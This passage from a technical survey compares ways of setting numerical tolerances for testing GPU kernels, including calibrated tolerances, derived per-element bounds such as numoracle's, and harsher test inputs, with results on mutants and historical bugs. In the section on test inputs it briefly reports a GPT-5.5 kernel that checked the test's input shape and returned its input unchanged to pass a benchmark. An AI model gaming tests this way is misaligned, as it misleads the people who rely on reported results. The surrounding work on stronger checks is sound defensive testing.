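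The extreme-value estimate gives an expected false-alarm rate, but a few dozen large errors can't determine ξ precisely. The method also works poorly for low-precision outputs. If the kernel and reference both store bf16, their differences are whole numbers of bf16 spacings, so M takes only a few distinct values and a smooth curve fits them badly.

### Sarkar's results

Sarkar applied the percentile rule to 8,076 test results from 26 small kernels, 16 correct and 10 with bugs typical of code written by language models. The kernels ran in fp16 and fp32 on one GPU model, and each combination of operation and format got its own absolute tolerance. Seven of the buggy kernels had a correct counterpart to calibrate on:

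| | Hand-picked tolerances | Calibrated tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy runs detected | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
| Correct runs rejected | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

These figures count individual runs rather than distinct bugs. Some of the buggy runs probably can't fail at any tolerance, because a faulty tail mask doesn't affect the output when the tensor divides evenly into tiles. Much of the gain comes from a softmax kernel with such a mask. In fp16, the calibrated tolerance caught 145 of this kernel's 219 runs, up from 62, which accounts for 83 of the 229 additional detections. In fp32, the detection rate for the same bug stayed at 61%.

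The 1.1% false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate, because Sarkar measured it on the same runs he used to set the tolerances. He lists a test on separate runs as future work.

The median calibrated tolerance was roughly 200 times tighter than the hand-picked one, and the largest reduction was 2,184-fold. Dividing the calibrated values by 1.5 shows where several of them come from:

| Operation | Format | Hand-picked atol | Calibrated atol | Reduction | Calibrated atol ÷ 1.5 | Outputs with this spacing |
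|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | fp16 | 0.05 | 2.29 × 10^-5 | 2,184× | 2^-16 | 1/64 to 1/32 |
| Tanh | fp16 | 0.05 | 4.58 × 10^-5 | 1,092× | 2^-15 | 1/32 to 1/16 |
| Softmax | fp16 | 0.02 | 2.29 × 10^-5 | 874× | 2^-16 | 1/64 to 1/32 |
| ELU | fp32 | 0.0001 | 1.79 × 10^-7 | 559× | 2^-23 | 1 to 2 |
| GELU | fp32 | 0.0001 | 7.15 × 10^-7 | 140× | 2^-21 | 4 to 8 |

The attention tolerance is one and a half fp16 spacings for outputs between 1/64 and 1/32. Above 1/32, neighbouring fp16 numbers are at least 3.05 × 10^-5 apart, which is more than the tolerance, so outputs in that range, including those between 0.5 and 1, have to match the reference exactly.

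Two correct kernels can easily differ by one spacing. The calibrated tolerance therefore suits the kernel and inputs that produced it, but could reject another correct attention kernel, or the same kernel on inputs with larger outputs. Allowing one spacing for all outputs up to 1 requires an atol of about 0.0005. The original hand-picked value of 0.05 is about 100 times larger, so it was still far too loose, though by less than the factor of 2,184 suggests.

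### Separating the final rounding from the rest

An absolute tolerance alone can also be much too loose, because the largest outputs determine it. In the earlier matrix multiplication with 4,096 terms and a bf16 output, the largest of the 16.8 million results are around 350. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart at that size, so rounding in the final store alone causes errors of up to 1. Sarkar's rule would set atol to about 1.5 for every output, but leaving out one product changes a result by only 0.64 on average.

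The tester can avoid this by setting rtol to cover the final store and calibrating only the remaining error. For each run, step 3 then records

M = max over i of (|output_i − reference_i| − rtol × |reference_i|).

If the reference is unrounded, an rtol of one unit roundoff (2^-8 for bf16) covers the rounding error from storing the output. The remaining error, from accumulation, is at most about 0.0004 in this example, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives an atol of 0.0006. The total allowance for an output near 1 then falls from 1.5 to about 0.0045. If the reference is also rounded to bf16, rtol has to be twice as large. Sarkar also expects that a tolerance scaled to the output would be tighter for operations such as matrix multiplication.

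### Calibrated tolerances on new inputs

In October 2026, Shi published a much harder test of calibration, using kernels from three libraries. The percentile rule, calibrated on earlier runs with a same-format PyTorch reference, rejected 32% of later correct runs from Liger-Kernel, 31% from Unsloth and 41% from vLLM. On normalization rows with almost no variance, it rejected 90–100%. Variants of the rule, including some with an fp64 reference, rejected 23–54% of correct runs.

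These rates are far above Sarkar's 1.1%, mainly because the later runs included inputs and tensor shapes that the calibration had not covered. The less accurate PyTorch reference probably added to the difference.

Shi also tried tolerances with atol = rtol, set separately for each Liger operation and format. For a realistic calibration, he used ten sets of normally distributed inputs with one tensor shape. For comparison, he searched a grid of atol and rtol values for the best pair in hindsight, using all the correct runs and mutants from the main test:

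| Calibration | Reference | Mutants detected (of 53) | Correct runs rejected, main inputs | Correct runs rejected, rows with almost no variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten input sets | PyTorch | 53 | 19.9% | 88% |
| Ten input sets | fp64 | 44 | 18.0% | 63% |
| Best in hindsight | PyTorch | 52 | 0 | 70% |
| Best in hindsight | fp64 | 51 | 0 | 52% |

A tester who always runs the same inputs can therefore calibrate a fixed tolerance on those inputs and get few false alarms. The tolerance becomes unreliable when the inputs change.

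A larger safety factor reduces both false alarms and the number of faults detected. Shi calibrated 400 configurations on the same ten input sets, varying the reference, whether each output had its own tolerance, the relation between atol and rtol, and the safety factor, which ranged from 1 to 16. Among configurations that rejected at most 1% of correct Liger runs in every group of inputs, the best detected 31 of the 53 mutants. Allowing 10% false alarms raised this to 42. Every configuration that detected 50 rejected at least 12% of correct runs on the main inputs and 35% on rows with almost no variance.

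The trade-off was milder for the other two libraries. With the same 1% limit, the best configurations detected 22 of 27 Unsloth mutants and 36 of 44 vLLM mutants, although for vLLM the limit applied to fewer groups of inputs.

Even a tolerance that meets the 1% limit may not suit other inputs. Shi took one such tolerance for each library and ran correct kernels from all three on four new kinds of input:

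| New inputs | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, with a median magnitude of 1 | 2.6% |
| Magnitudes spread from 0.001 to 1,000 | 29.1% |
| Normal values with 1,000 added | 30.1% |
| Magnitudes close to the smallest the format can hold | 0.1% |

The low rate in the last row is not a success, because atol accepts almost any output that small.

Shi ran these tests to support a competing method, which derives a tolerance from each input and detected 50 of the 53 Liger mutants without a false alarm. Ten sets of normal inputs are also a narrow basis for calibration. A careful tester would add inputs with heavy tails, large offsets and nearly constant rows. Adding them reduces false alarms on such inputs but raises the tolerance for all others.

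Calibration can still improve on hand-picked constants. In Shi's replay of seven historical bugs in Liger and Unsloth, tolerances calibrated against fp64 detected six on at least some inputs. They caught a layer-normalization bug on all 40 inputs and never rejected the corrected version, but they did reject some corrected versions for the other bugs. Shi could also replay the projects' own pre-fix tests for four of the seven bugs, and those tests missed three of the four.

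### Calibrating a coefficient

The main reason calibrated tolerances don't carry over to new inputs is that rounding error grows with the terms being added. *MKEvolve* reports the largest error of a correct fp32 matrix product, with 1,024 terms per output, for several kinds of input. The next table divides each error by Σ|x_i y_i|, the expected sum of the terms' magnitudes:

| Inputs | Largest error | Σ\|x_i y_i\| | Ratio |
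|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.0–2.6 × 10^-8 | 0.065 | 3–4 × 10^-7 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.0–2.7 × 10^-4 | 650 | 3–4 × 10^-7 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 0.019–0.028 | 65,000 | 3–4 × 10^-7 |
| Uniform from −100 to 100 | 0.63–0.88 | 2.6 million | 2–3 × 10^-7 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 5.2–6.7 × 10^-4 | 260 | 20–26 × 10^-7 |

The error varies by a factor of more than 40 million, but the ratio of error to Σ|x_i y_i| varies by a factor of only about ten. A tester can therefore calibrate the ratio and multiply it by Σ|x_i y_i| to set the tolerance for each new input. The calibration should include positive inputs, which have the largest ratio. A tolerance set from 1.5 times the ratio measured only on normal inputs would reject correct runs on inputs between 0 and 1.

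Gao and colleagues use a calibrated coefficient in this way to detect hardware faults during matrix multiplication. Their check computes the sum of each output row in two ways and compares the results. The threshold is the coefficient times a quantity calculated from the means and variances of the two matrices. On an H100, the coefficient is about two unit roundoffs for bf16 and fp16 outputs at every matrix size, while for fp32 it grows with the square root of the size.

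The check raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, across four input distributions. But its bf16 thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual differences, and it detected at most 20% of faults that flipped the lowest exponent bit of an output, which doubles or halves the value. A threshold set as a coefficient times a quantity computed from the inputs adjusts to those inputs, but it can still be loose if that quantity overestimates the error.

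### Comparing tolerances without known-correct kernels

Zhang and colleagues chose between tolerances of 10^-3 and 10^-4 for fp32 KernelBench tasks by comparing seven models' scores at each tolerance. They did not measure kernels they knew to be correct. On single-operation tasks, the tighter tolerance reduced the share solved by 6 to 25 percentage points for five models and by at most 2 points for the other two. The largest reduction was about 6 points on tasks with several fused operations and 10 points on complete neural networks.

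The tighter tolerance also raised most models' average speed on single-operation tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.46 to 0.85 times PyTorch's speed. Zhang and colleagues call this selection bias, because the average includes only solved tasks. If GPT-5.5's remaining kernels were the same at both tolerances, its kernels for the 16 tasks that dropped out averaged about 0.16 times PyTorch's speed. A benchmark should therefore use the same set of tasks when comparing speeds across tolerances.

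Neither the selection effect nor Zhang and colleagues' error estimate for a sum of a million terms shows which tolerance is right. With the correct unit roundoff, the estimate falls to about 6 × 10^-5, which is below the stricter tolerance.

They also estimate that the error from a chain of sums and nonlinear functions can reach 6 × 10^-4, or 3 × 10^-4 after the correction. This would still justify a tolerance above 10^-4 for chained operations, but the stricter tolerance mostly affected single-operation tasks. Some of those, such as layer normalization, contain several sums. The explanation doesn't fit softmax, which Zhang and colleagues list among the affected operations. Even an output of all zeros passes KernelBench's softmax task at 10^-4, so rounding error can't make a correct kernel fail that task.

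A tester could settle the question by running correct fp32 kernels with several summation orders on the disputed tasks and checking whether any errors relative to fp64 results exceed 10^-4.

### Chained operations

A tolerance on the final output of several operations has to cover the rounding error of all of them, and later operations can hide an earlier fault. *MKEvolve* tested this on two bf16 blocks from language models. One was causal attention, where each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The other was a feed-forward block with layer normalization, a matrix multiplication, GELU, another matrix multiplication, and a residual connection that adds the original input to the result.

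Five bugs were inserted into the attention block and six into the feed-forward block. None of the fixed thresholds tried on the final output both accepted the correct runs and caught every bug.

The researchers then checked the output of each operation separately. They ran the correct version 20 times and set each operation's atol to the largest error observed plus three standard deviations, with rtol at zero. The next table compares this method with the best fixed threshold on the final output, over 20 runs per bug:

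| Bug | Final output only | Each operation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: softmax doesn't subtract the row maximum | 0 | 12 |
| Attention: bf16 accumulator | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward: normalization doesn't subtract the mean | 5 | 20 |
| Feed-forward: GELU replaced by an approximation | 0 | 20 |
| Feed-forward: bf16 accumulator | 0 | 0 |
| The other six bugs | 20 each | 20 each |

Neither method rejected a correct bf16 run. In fp32, where rounding errors are much smaller, the two methods performed almost equally well.

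To explain the difference, *MKEvolve* defines a feasibility gap:

gap = smallest error of the buggy version − largest error of the correct version.

If the gap is positive, some threshold separates the two versions on the tested runs. For the approximate GELU, the gap is −0.0022 at the final output, so no threshold there can separate them. The gap is +0.016 directly after the GELU, so a threshold there can separate them on these runs.

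Checking operations separately accounts for only part of the improvement. For the normalization bug, the gap at the final output is +0.059, so a threshold between 10^-2 and 10^-1 could have detected it in all 20 runs, but the only thresholds tried there were powers of ten. Calibrating a single tolerance for the final output would probably have produced 15 of the 35 additional detections in the feed-forward block.

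The safety margin can also make the check miss bugs. The softmax bug has a gap of +0.0002 directly after the softmax, but the check missed it in 8 of 20 runs, probably because adding three standard deviations raised the tolerance above some of the faulty kernel's errors.

Each additional check is another chance to reject a correct kernel, and the method rejected one of 20 correct fp32 feed-forward runs. After 20 calibration runs, a new run can have a nearly 5% chance of exceeding the observed maximum for each operation. A tester who checks many operations therefore needs many more calibration runs.

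Checking each operation also requires its output, which a fused kernel normally doesn't store. *MKEvolve* builds large kernels from smaller ones that it can test separately. A single fused kernel needs a test version that also writes out its intermediate results.

The tester should still check the final output. If every operation is accurate, the total error is bounded, but the bound depends on how much later operations magnify earlier errors. A mistake in connecting the operations, such as passing the wrong tensor to the next one, may show up only in the final output.

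## Deriving an error bound for each output element

A tester can calculate how large a correct kernel's errors may be instead of measuring them. The calculation uses the number formats, the length of each sum and, in the more detailed methods, the input values. It needs no earlier runs of a correct kernel, so it also works for a new operation. The simplest methods use one formula for the whole output, while the most detailed one gives each element its own bound.

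### Formulas based on formats and sum length

The formula proposed for the aiter library, given earlier, is of the simplest kind. It calculates both tolerances from the formats' unit roundoffs and the number of terms, K, and scales atol by the power of two just below the largest reference value.

The running example is a matrix multiplication with 4,096 terms per output, standard normal bf16 inputs, an fp32 accumulator and a bf16 output. K times the accumulator's unit roundoff is 2^-12, which is less than bf16's 2^-8, so the bf16 terms determine both tolerances. The largest of the 16.8 million outputs is around 350, which makes the power of two 256. With the safety factor f set to 1:

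rtol = 2^-8 ≈ 0.004

atol = 256 × 2 × 2^-8 = 2

For the largest outputs, adjacent bf16 values are 2 apart, so a correct kernel may differ from a bf16 reference by that much. But the formula allows an error of 2 for every output. Leaving out one product changes an output by 0.64 on average and would usually pass. About 2.5% of the outputs, or 420,000, are below 2 in magnitude, and a kernel could replace all of them with zero and still pass.

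The length of the sum, K, doesn't affect this rtol until it exceeds 65,536. With a bf16 accumulator, the rtol grows too quickly with K. At K = 4,096, K times the unit roundoff is 16, and an rtol of 16 accepts an output of all zeros against any reference.

The formula can also be too strict, and in Shi's tests it rejected nearly all correct runs of vLLM's Mamba2 kernels. Those kernels chain several sums and multiplications, and a single K can't account for the rounding between them. The low-precision PyTorch reference probably added to the false rejections.

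AMD's ck_tile documentation lists two functions, get_relative_threshold and get_absolute_threshold. Both take the computation, output and accumulator formats and the number of accumulations, and get_absolute_threshold also takes the largest possible value. The number of accumulations defaults to 1, so a tester who forgets to set it presumably gets a threshold for a single addition, however long the sum is.

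### Thresholds that grow with the square root of the length

Shah and Shrestha use the √n rule from the earlier section on rounding error. Their verifier allows a kernel that reorders a sum of N terms an absolute error of about

4 × ε × √N × scale,

where ε is the arithmetic precision and scale is the size of the values. If ε is the accumulator's unit roundoff and scale is the sum of the terms' magnitudes, this is approximately Higham and Mary's probabilistic bound with λ = 4. In the running example it gives 0.04, and the tester has to add an allowance for the final store.

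In this bound, ε must be the accumulator's unit roundoff. If it were bf16's instead, 4 × 2^-8 × √4,096 would equal 1, so the tolerance would equal the scale and an output of zeros would pass.

A λ of 4 is also too small for a large matrix, because the probabilistic bound then allows about 11,000 failures among 16.8 million outputs. Correct kernels are unlikely to fail in the running example, but only because their actual errors are about a hundred times smaller than the limit.

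Shah and Shrestha argue that a threshold can be derived for an operation seen only once, whereas calibrating one requires a collection of correct runs. Their own thresholds were still partly calibrated, since they fitted the tolerance model to six of their kernels. To test the thresholds, they added errors of known size to correct outputs and recorded the size at which each check began to fail. Each recorded size was larger than the error of a correct kernel and smaller than that of a wrong one. The narrowest margin was a factor of 1.2, in a deliberately lenient check on inputs that expose a bad summation order.

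### Using the statistics of the inputs

A formula that uses only N and one scale ignores how the values are distributed. V-ABFT, the row-sum check by Gao and colleagues from the previous section, uses the means and variances of the two matrices instead. For a product C = A × B, one calculation adds the elements of a row of C, and the other multiplies the corresponding row of A by a column that contains the row sums of B. The allowed difference between them is

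T = e_max × (N|μ_A| Σ|μ_k| + c√(Nμ_A² Σσ_k² + N²σ_A² Σμ_k²) + c√N σ_A √(Σσ_k²)).

N is the number of columns in B, μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation of the row of A, and μ_k and σ_k are those of row k of B. The constant c is 2.5, and e_max is the coefficient that Gao and colleagues measured on each kind of hardware. The first term covers errors that add up because the matrices have non-zero means, and the other two cover random variation, which partly cancels.

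Calculating the exact variances would take extra time, so the method uses an upper limit:

variance ≤ (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum).

The three statistics need only one pass over the data. For a row of 4,096 standard normal values, the limit is about 13 times the true variance, so the threshold is looser but safe.

V-ABFT's fp32 and fp64 thresholds are 7 to 20 times the actual difference. According to Gao and colleagues, worst-case formulas give thresholds 10,000 to 100,000 times too large, and an earlier probabilistic method, A-ABFT, gives thresholds 160 to 4,200 times too large.

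Even so, a check on row sums can't replace a check on each element. In the running example, a rough estimate of T is 1,400, while a typical output is 64, so a kernel could get an ordinary output completely wrong without exceeding the threshold.

Most of that allowance comes from rounding the sums to bf16 when the kernel stores them. If the kernel compares the sums while they are still in fp32, e_max falls from 0.008 to about 10^-6 and T falls to about 0.2. The check could then usually detect a single missing product in a row of 4,096 outputs. Comparing in fp32 requires access to the accumulator, so the tester has to modify the kernel.

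### How numoracle derives a bound

The formulas so far cover a single sum or matrix product. Fused kernels combine several operations, and each one can magnify or reduce the errors of those before it. Shi's numoracle, a Python library described in a preprint from October 2026, follows these errors from the inputs to each output element:

1. The tester writes a reference that resembles ordinary PyTorch code, but states the format to which each operation rounds. For the forward pass of Liger's RMSNorm, for example, it sums the squares in fp32, rounds the normalized row to bf16, multiplies by the weights in fp32 and stores the result in bf16.
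2. numoracle evaluates the reference in fp64. For each element it keeps the value v and a description of the errors that a correct kernel could have made up to that point.
3. Each operation passes on the existing errors and adds its own. Multiplying by 3 triples an error. A function such as an exponential multiplies it by the function's slope at v, with extra allowances for the curvature and for the hardware's approximation.
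4. At the end, numoracle converts the description into a bound B for each output element. The kernel fails if any output differs from v by more than B.

numoracle separates errors that may all have the same sign from other errors. The first group includes errors from approximate functions, truncation in tensor cores and clipping in a quantizer. numoracle adds these at full magnitude and calls the total D.

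The second kind comes from ordinary rounding to nearest, which may go up or down. For these errors, numoracle keeps a worst-case total W and a smaller scale R, which takes account of independent errors partly cancelling. The bound is

B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ)).

N is now the number of output elements in the call, and δ is the acceptable probability of rejecting a correct kernel, which Shi sets to one in a million. λ grows slowly with the size of the output, from 5.6 for one element to 8.1 for 16.8 million. The choice of δ also has little effect, as raising it to one in a thousand changed the result of only 21 faulty runs in Shi's tests.

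### Shared and independent errors

R depends on whether errors have a common source. Two independent errors of sizes a and b combine to √(a² + b²) (adding in quadrature). If both come from the same rounding, they can't cancel by chance, so they combine to a + b.

The earlier example of 4,096 ones multiplied by 1 + 3/512, where rounding the multiplier makes the sum too large by 8, shows the difference. The allowance for that one rounding is about 0.0039, and the two ways of combining 4,096 such allowances give very different bounds:

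- **Independent errors:** R is √4,096 × 0.0039, or about 0.25. Multiplying by λ = 5.6 gives a bound of 1.42, so the check rejects every correct kernel.
- **One shared error:** The total is 4,096 × 0.0039, or 16.1. The fp32 additions can contribute another 1.0 in the worst case, which makes the bound 17.1. The correct kernel's error of 8 is 47% of it.

To choose the right rule, numoracle records the tensor axes along which an error is shared. When the kernel broadcasts a value along an axis, using it at many positions, numoracle adds that axis to the record. If the kernel later sums along that axis, numoracle adds the errors directly. In a matrix product, an error in one element of the first matrix affects a whole row of the output, so numoracle marks the error as shared across the columns.

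numoracle also records which rounding operations contributed to each error, because two values computed from the same rounded number have related errors. A matrix multiplied by its own transpose is one case where this matters.

Ordinary tests may not reveal a mistake in this bookkeeping. When Shi deliberately ignored the shared axes, the median bounds did not change for fp8 matrix products, 4-bit matrix products, or a cross-entropy loss, but the error did appear in the example with the repeated multiplier.

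For many kernels, the tester need not assume that rounding errors average out. numoracle has a fixed-input mode that uses the worst-case total W throughout. Among runs in which a fault changed the output, this mode reduced the detection rate from 93.4% to 89.7% for Liger, from 91.6% to 87.0% for Unsloth, and hardly at all for vLLM. Rounding in the final store dominates the bounds for these kernels. The mode is a worse choice for quantized matrix products and cross-entropy, where it made the bounds 2.2 to 4.4 times as wide.

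### The rounding-interval check

The bound B allows the same error above and below v, but rounding in the final store is more predictable than this symmetric range implies. numoracle's second check, the rounding-interval check introduced earlier for fp8 outputs, takes the range of values permitted before the store, rounds both ends, and rejects any output outside the rounded range.

Suppose the exact value in the running example is 100.4. With an accumulator that rounds to nearest, numoracle allows an error of about 0.08 before the store. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart at this magnitude, and both 100.32 and 100.48 round to 100.5, so a correct kernel can store only 100.5.

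A faulty kernel that truncates would store 100, an error of 0.4. The symmetric bound at this element is about 1.0, so the first check accepts this value. The bound is large because the final store accounts for most of R. Multiplying R by λ would exceed the worst case, so numoracle uses W, which includes the full worst-case error of the accumulation. The interval check handles the store separately and can use the smaller probabilistic bound for the accumulation.

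The advantage disappears when the error before the store is large compared with the spacing. On a tensor core that adds 16 products at a time, numoracle's worst-case allowance for truncation is 1.4 in this example. The permitted outputs range from 99 to 102, so the truncated value of 100 passes. The actual accumulation error with these inputs is probably about a thousand times smaller than the allowance. A calibrated tolerance would be much tighter here, but only for inputs like those used to calibrate it.

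In Shi's tests, numoracle without the interval check missed about 16% of the runs in which it had detected a truncating store in Liger or Unsloth. It still detected the same number of mutants, because the symmetric bound caught each of those mutants on at least one other input. The interval check therefore matters most when a test uses few inputs.

### False alarms and detected mutants

Shi evaluated numoracle on 13 operators written in Triton. Eleven came from Liger and Unsloth and included normalization, activation functions, rotary embeddings and cross-entropy, each with its backward pass. The other two were vLLM's Mamba2 kernels. Each operator ran in bf16, fp16 and fp32 with four tensor shapes, on an A100 and an RTX PRO 6000.

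The tests for false alarms included 3,960 runs of the original kernels and 30,000 runs of variants that were also correct. The variants changed block sizes, numbers of threads or the order of additions, all of which the precision plan permits. numoracle rejected none of the 33,960 runs on either GPU. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 23% of the Liger variant runs, 28% of the Unsloth ones and all of the vLLM ones.

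These results don't confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million, since there were too few runs and many shared the same inputs. In addition, that rate, like the √n bound, applies to a model of rounding rather than to repeated runs of a kernel.

To measure detection, Shi inserted faults such as an extra rounding, a truncating store, a lower-precision accumulator or a tail mask shifted by one position. The next table gives the results on the RTX PRO 6000:

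| Check | Liger (of 53) | Unsloth (of 27) | vLLM (of 44) | All (of 124) | Correct runs rejected (of 3,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 50 | 25 | 41 | 116 | 0 |
| aiter formula, f = 1 | 30 | 21 | 32 | 83 | 646 |
| atol = rtol = 10^-2 | 26 | 19 | 31 | 76 | 208 |
| PyTorch defaults | 40 | 19 | 0 | 59 | 1,210 |

(The last column leaves out 360 runs on rows with almost no variance.)

The libraries' own tests don't cover every format. On the inputs they do cover, their tolerances detected 77 mutants and numoracle detected 106. The largest difference was on Liger's 11 truncating stores, where numoracle detected all 11 and the best fixed check detected 3.

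numoracle's advantage is mostly in the 16-bit formats. It rejected 85% of the bf16 runs and 83% of the fp16 runs of Liger mutants, but only 43% of the fp32 runs, about the same as PyTorch's defaults and the aiter formula. Triton's fast exponentials and divisions need allowances that are large compared with ordinary fp32 rounding, and small faults fit inside them.

This explains three of the eight missed mutants. In those three, the kernel adds the small constant ε in the wrong place during normalization. In fp32, PyTorch's default test detected these faults on 31 to 38 inputs.

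One of the other missed mutants, a change to Unsloth's rotary embeddings, made the output more accurate than the original kernel's. Three vLLM mutants had the same largest error as the correct kernel. The last mutant added one rounding step to Liger's loss calculation.

The study is a preprint, and Shi designed the method, the references and the mutants. The mutants may not resemble the faults that programmers or AI systems introduce. The comparison covers only three libraries and one compiler version, although others can repeat it with the published code and data.

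### Results on historical bugs

Real bugs are a better test of whether the method is useful. Shi ran seven Liger and Unsloth kernels from before and after a fix on the same inputs. A detection required the check to reject the old version and accept the corrected one. The next table compares numoracle with a tolerance calibrated beforehand on normal inputs, using an fp64 reference for both:

| Pull request and fault | Inputs | numoracle: detected | Calibrated: detected | Calibrated: corrected version rejected |
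|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liger 92: RMSNorm converts to fp32 at the wrong points | 160 | 149 | 91 | 16 |
| Liger 986: GEGLU omits a rounding that Hugging Face performs | 80 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Liger 1329: cross-entropy stores a gradient in low precision too early | 80 | 49 | 39 | 1 |
| Liger 1433: fused loss keeps a matrix product in low precision | 200 | 128 | 65 | 82 |
| Liger 1498: layer normalization saves row statistics in low precision | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
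| Unsloth 10616: cross-entropy does not restore a padding mask | 120 | 120 | 118 | 2 |
| Unsloth 10617: RMSNorm mishandles gradients with gaps in memory | 560 | 440 | 424 | 21 |

numoracle never rejected a corrected version. Its one complete miss was pull request 986, which concerned parity with Hugging Face, not accuracy.

numoracle also found both of vLLM's Mamba2 bugs described earlier. It detected the wrong memory offset in all 120 runs, compared with 75 for a tolerance of 10^-2. It detected the second fault, in the decay of the initial state, in 83 of 90 runs and accepted every run of the corrected kernel.

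A fixed tolerance can do almost as well as numoracle when the tester chooses it after seeing the bug. On the seven Liger and Unsloth bugs, the best tolerance chosen this way, with an fp64 reference, raised no false alarms on the corrected versions. It detected one more case than numoracle for pull request 1433, the same number for four others, and fewer for 92 and 1329. A developer can't choose this tolerance before knowing the bug, and Shi's results under input shift, covered in the previous section, suggest that it would not suit other inputs.

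The hardware also affects what a derived bound can detect. For pull request 1433, there were 128 detections on the RTX PRO 6000 and 86 on the A100. The A100 adds fewer products at a time and therefore truncates more often, so numoracle has to allow a larger error.

### Costs and assumptions

On the RTX PRO 6000, a forward and backward call to a Liger kernel took about 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. Checking its outputs took 5 to 14 milliseconds, a median of 83 times as long, and the ratio on the A100 was about the same. Building the reference took another 11 milliseconds. This is fast enough for a test suite. In a search over 10,000 generated kernels with 20 inputs each, building the reference and checking the outputs would add 70 minutes if the two steps together took 21 milliseconds each time. The reference and its bounds depend only on the inputs, so the tester could build them once and reuse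 them for every candidate.

Writing the reference takes more effort. The references for Liger need 10 to 29 lines each, and the one for Mamba2 needs 145, including helper functions. The tester has to know where the kernel may round and describe those roundings correctly. During development, one of Shi's plans treated a bf16 product as fp32, which caused false alarms until an audit corrected it. A plan that permits too much rounding is harder to notice, because the check then accepts faulty kernels.

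The bounds also depend on how the hardware behaves. The measurements of approximate functions and tensor-core truncation described earlier take less than a minute, and the tester has to repeat them for each new GPU or compiler version. They can show that an assumption is wrong, but they can't rule out a larger error on an untested input. For pull request 1433, Shi assumed without measuring that NVIDIA's cuBLAS library accumulates the same way as Triton.

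numoracle reports a result as inconclusive if a correct kernel's value could overflow or leave a function's valid domain within the error bound. When Shi tested correct kernels on unusual inputs, this happened in 634 of 17,016 runs (3.7%) per GPU. All 634 runs tested fp16 activation functions with outputs close to 65,504, the largest finite fp16 value. The exact outputs were finite, but the upper ends of their error ranges overflowed.

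An earlier version lacked this safeguard and counted the same runs as passes. Shi added it and reran the affected cases. A test suite should count inconclusive results separately, because counting them as passes would hide untested cases, and counting them as failures would penalize correct kernels. When a result is inconclusive, the tester could use smaller inputs.

### Faults within the permitted error

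A better bound can't detect every fault, because a wrong kernel may return an output that a correct one could also return. Shi calls this the single-run limit.

A mutant may pass because the bound is too loose, which a more careful error analysis can fix. But if the fault's effect is smaller than legitimate rounding error, the tester needs different inputs or more detailed outputs. The misplaced ε, for example, has almost no effect on ordinary rows, but numoracle detected it every time on rows whose mean square or variance was close to ε.

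Two of the faults in the cross-entropy kernel changed the loss of individual rows, but the kernel returned only the average, which hid them. When Shi made the kernel return every row's loss, numoracle detected one fault in 138 of 240 runs and the other in 157 of 240. None of the fixed tolerances detected either fault in any run.

numoracle's default bound may itself exclude some extremely unlikely outputs of correct kernels. A fault that stays within the bound is therefore not necessarily undetectable, and Shi does not claim that another check would miss it too.

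Combining many runs averages out random rounding errors and can reveal a fault that shifts every result in the same direction. But correct kernels can also have systematic errors, so a consistent shift does not necessarily indicate a fault. The gradient from Unsloth's correct rotary-embedding kernel deviated from the fp64 reference in the same direction in every run. Correct normalization kernels had errors in the same direction in 56–64% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from unbiased errors.

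A test that pooled these runs would eventually reject the correct kernels unless it allowed for their bias. With that allowance, it could still detect some faults. For example, two of the vLLM mutants that numoracle missed truncate their outputs, and their results were biased toward zero in 95–97% of runs. Shi leaves the design of a pooled test, including how much bias to allow, to future work.

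## Test inputs, and checks that need no tolerance

A tolerance limits a kernel's error only on the inputs the tester runs. If a fault doesn't change the output on those inputs, the kernel passes even with a tolerance of zero. If the inputs magnify rounding error, correct kernels fail at a tolerance suited to inputs that magnify it less. The tester therefore has to choose the inputs and the tolerance together.

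### Faults that the usual inputs hide

KernelBench draws most of its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such inputs unchanged, so comparing outputs can't reveal that a kernel omits it, however tight the tolerance. Drawing more inputs from the same range doesn't help, because none of them will be negative.

The GPT-5.5 kernel with the 374-fold speedup exploited this. According to Zhang and colleagues, it checked that its input had the shape used in the test and then returned the input unchanged.

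Softmax kernels normally subtract a row's maximum before exponentiating, because an fp32 exponential overflows for inputs above about 88. Du and colleagues point out that testing with the same inputs, which are below 1, can never reveal that a kernel has left out this step.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU that overwrites its input tensor, which the reference leaves unchanged. Catching this requires both negative inputs and a comparison of the input tensor before and after the call. Li and colleagues tested 838 generated CUDA kernels, of which 548 passed on five random draws. On a wider set of inputs, 136 of the 548 failed in fp32. Another 362 failed only in fp16 or bf16, mostly because they did not accept those data types, which their publishers may never have promised to support.

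Changing the inputs can also make a useless tolerance useful. On the softmax over 393,216 elements, for example, an output of all zeros passes at 10^-4. If the tester sets one element of each row to 20, the output for that element is about 0.9986, so zeros fail even at 10^-2. This makes the other outputs even smaller, so the tester should use this input as well as the ordinary one. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, suggest inputs between 0 and 10 instead, but zeros would still pass at 10^-4 because the largest output would be only about 10/393,216, or 0.000025.

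### How harsh the inputs can be

Zhang and colleagues require each kernel to pass under all four of their input scalings, which are meant to reveal different faults:

| Scaling | Faults it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|
| × 1 | The same faults as the standard test |
| × 3 | Overflow in exponentials, larger errors in long sums |
| × 0.01 | Underflow, division by a very small variance, mistakes with ε |
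| × −1 | Wrong handling of negative numbers, including the ReLU shortcut |

The scaling leaves integers and zeros unchanged, so triangular and sparse matrices keep their structure. The filter for invalid inputs described earlier removed only 2 of 1,000.

Larger scaling factors would not necessarily be better. Du and colleagues found that scaling the inputs by 300 makes a correct fp32 kernel fail at a tolerance of 10^-2 when it sums 4,096 terms with mixed signs. The scaling raises the typical rounding error of such a sum from 0.00007, the earlier estimate for standard normal terms, to about 0.02. Where the terms cancel to nearly zero, the test allows an error of only 0.01.

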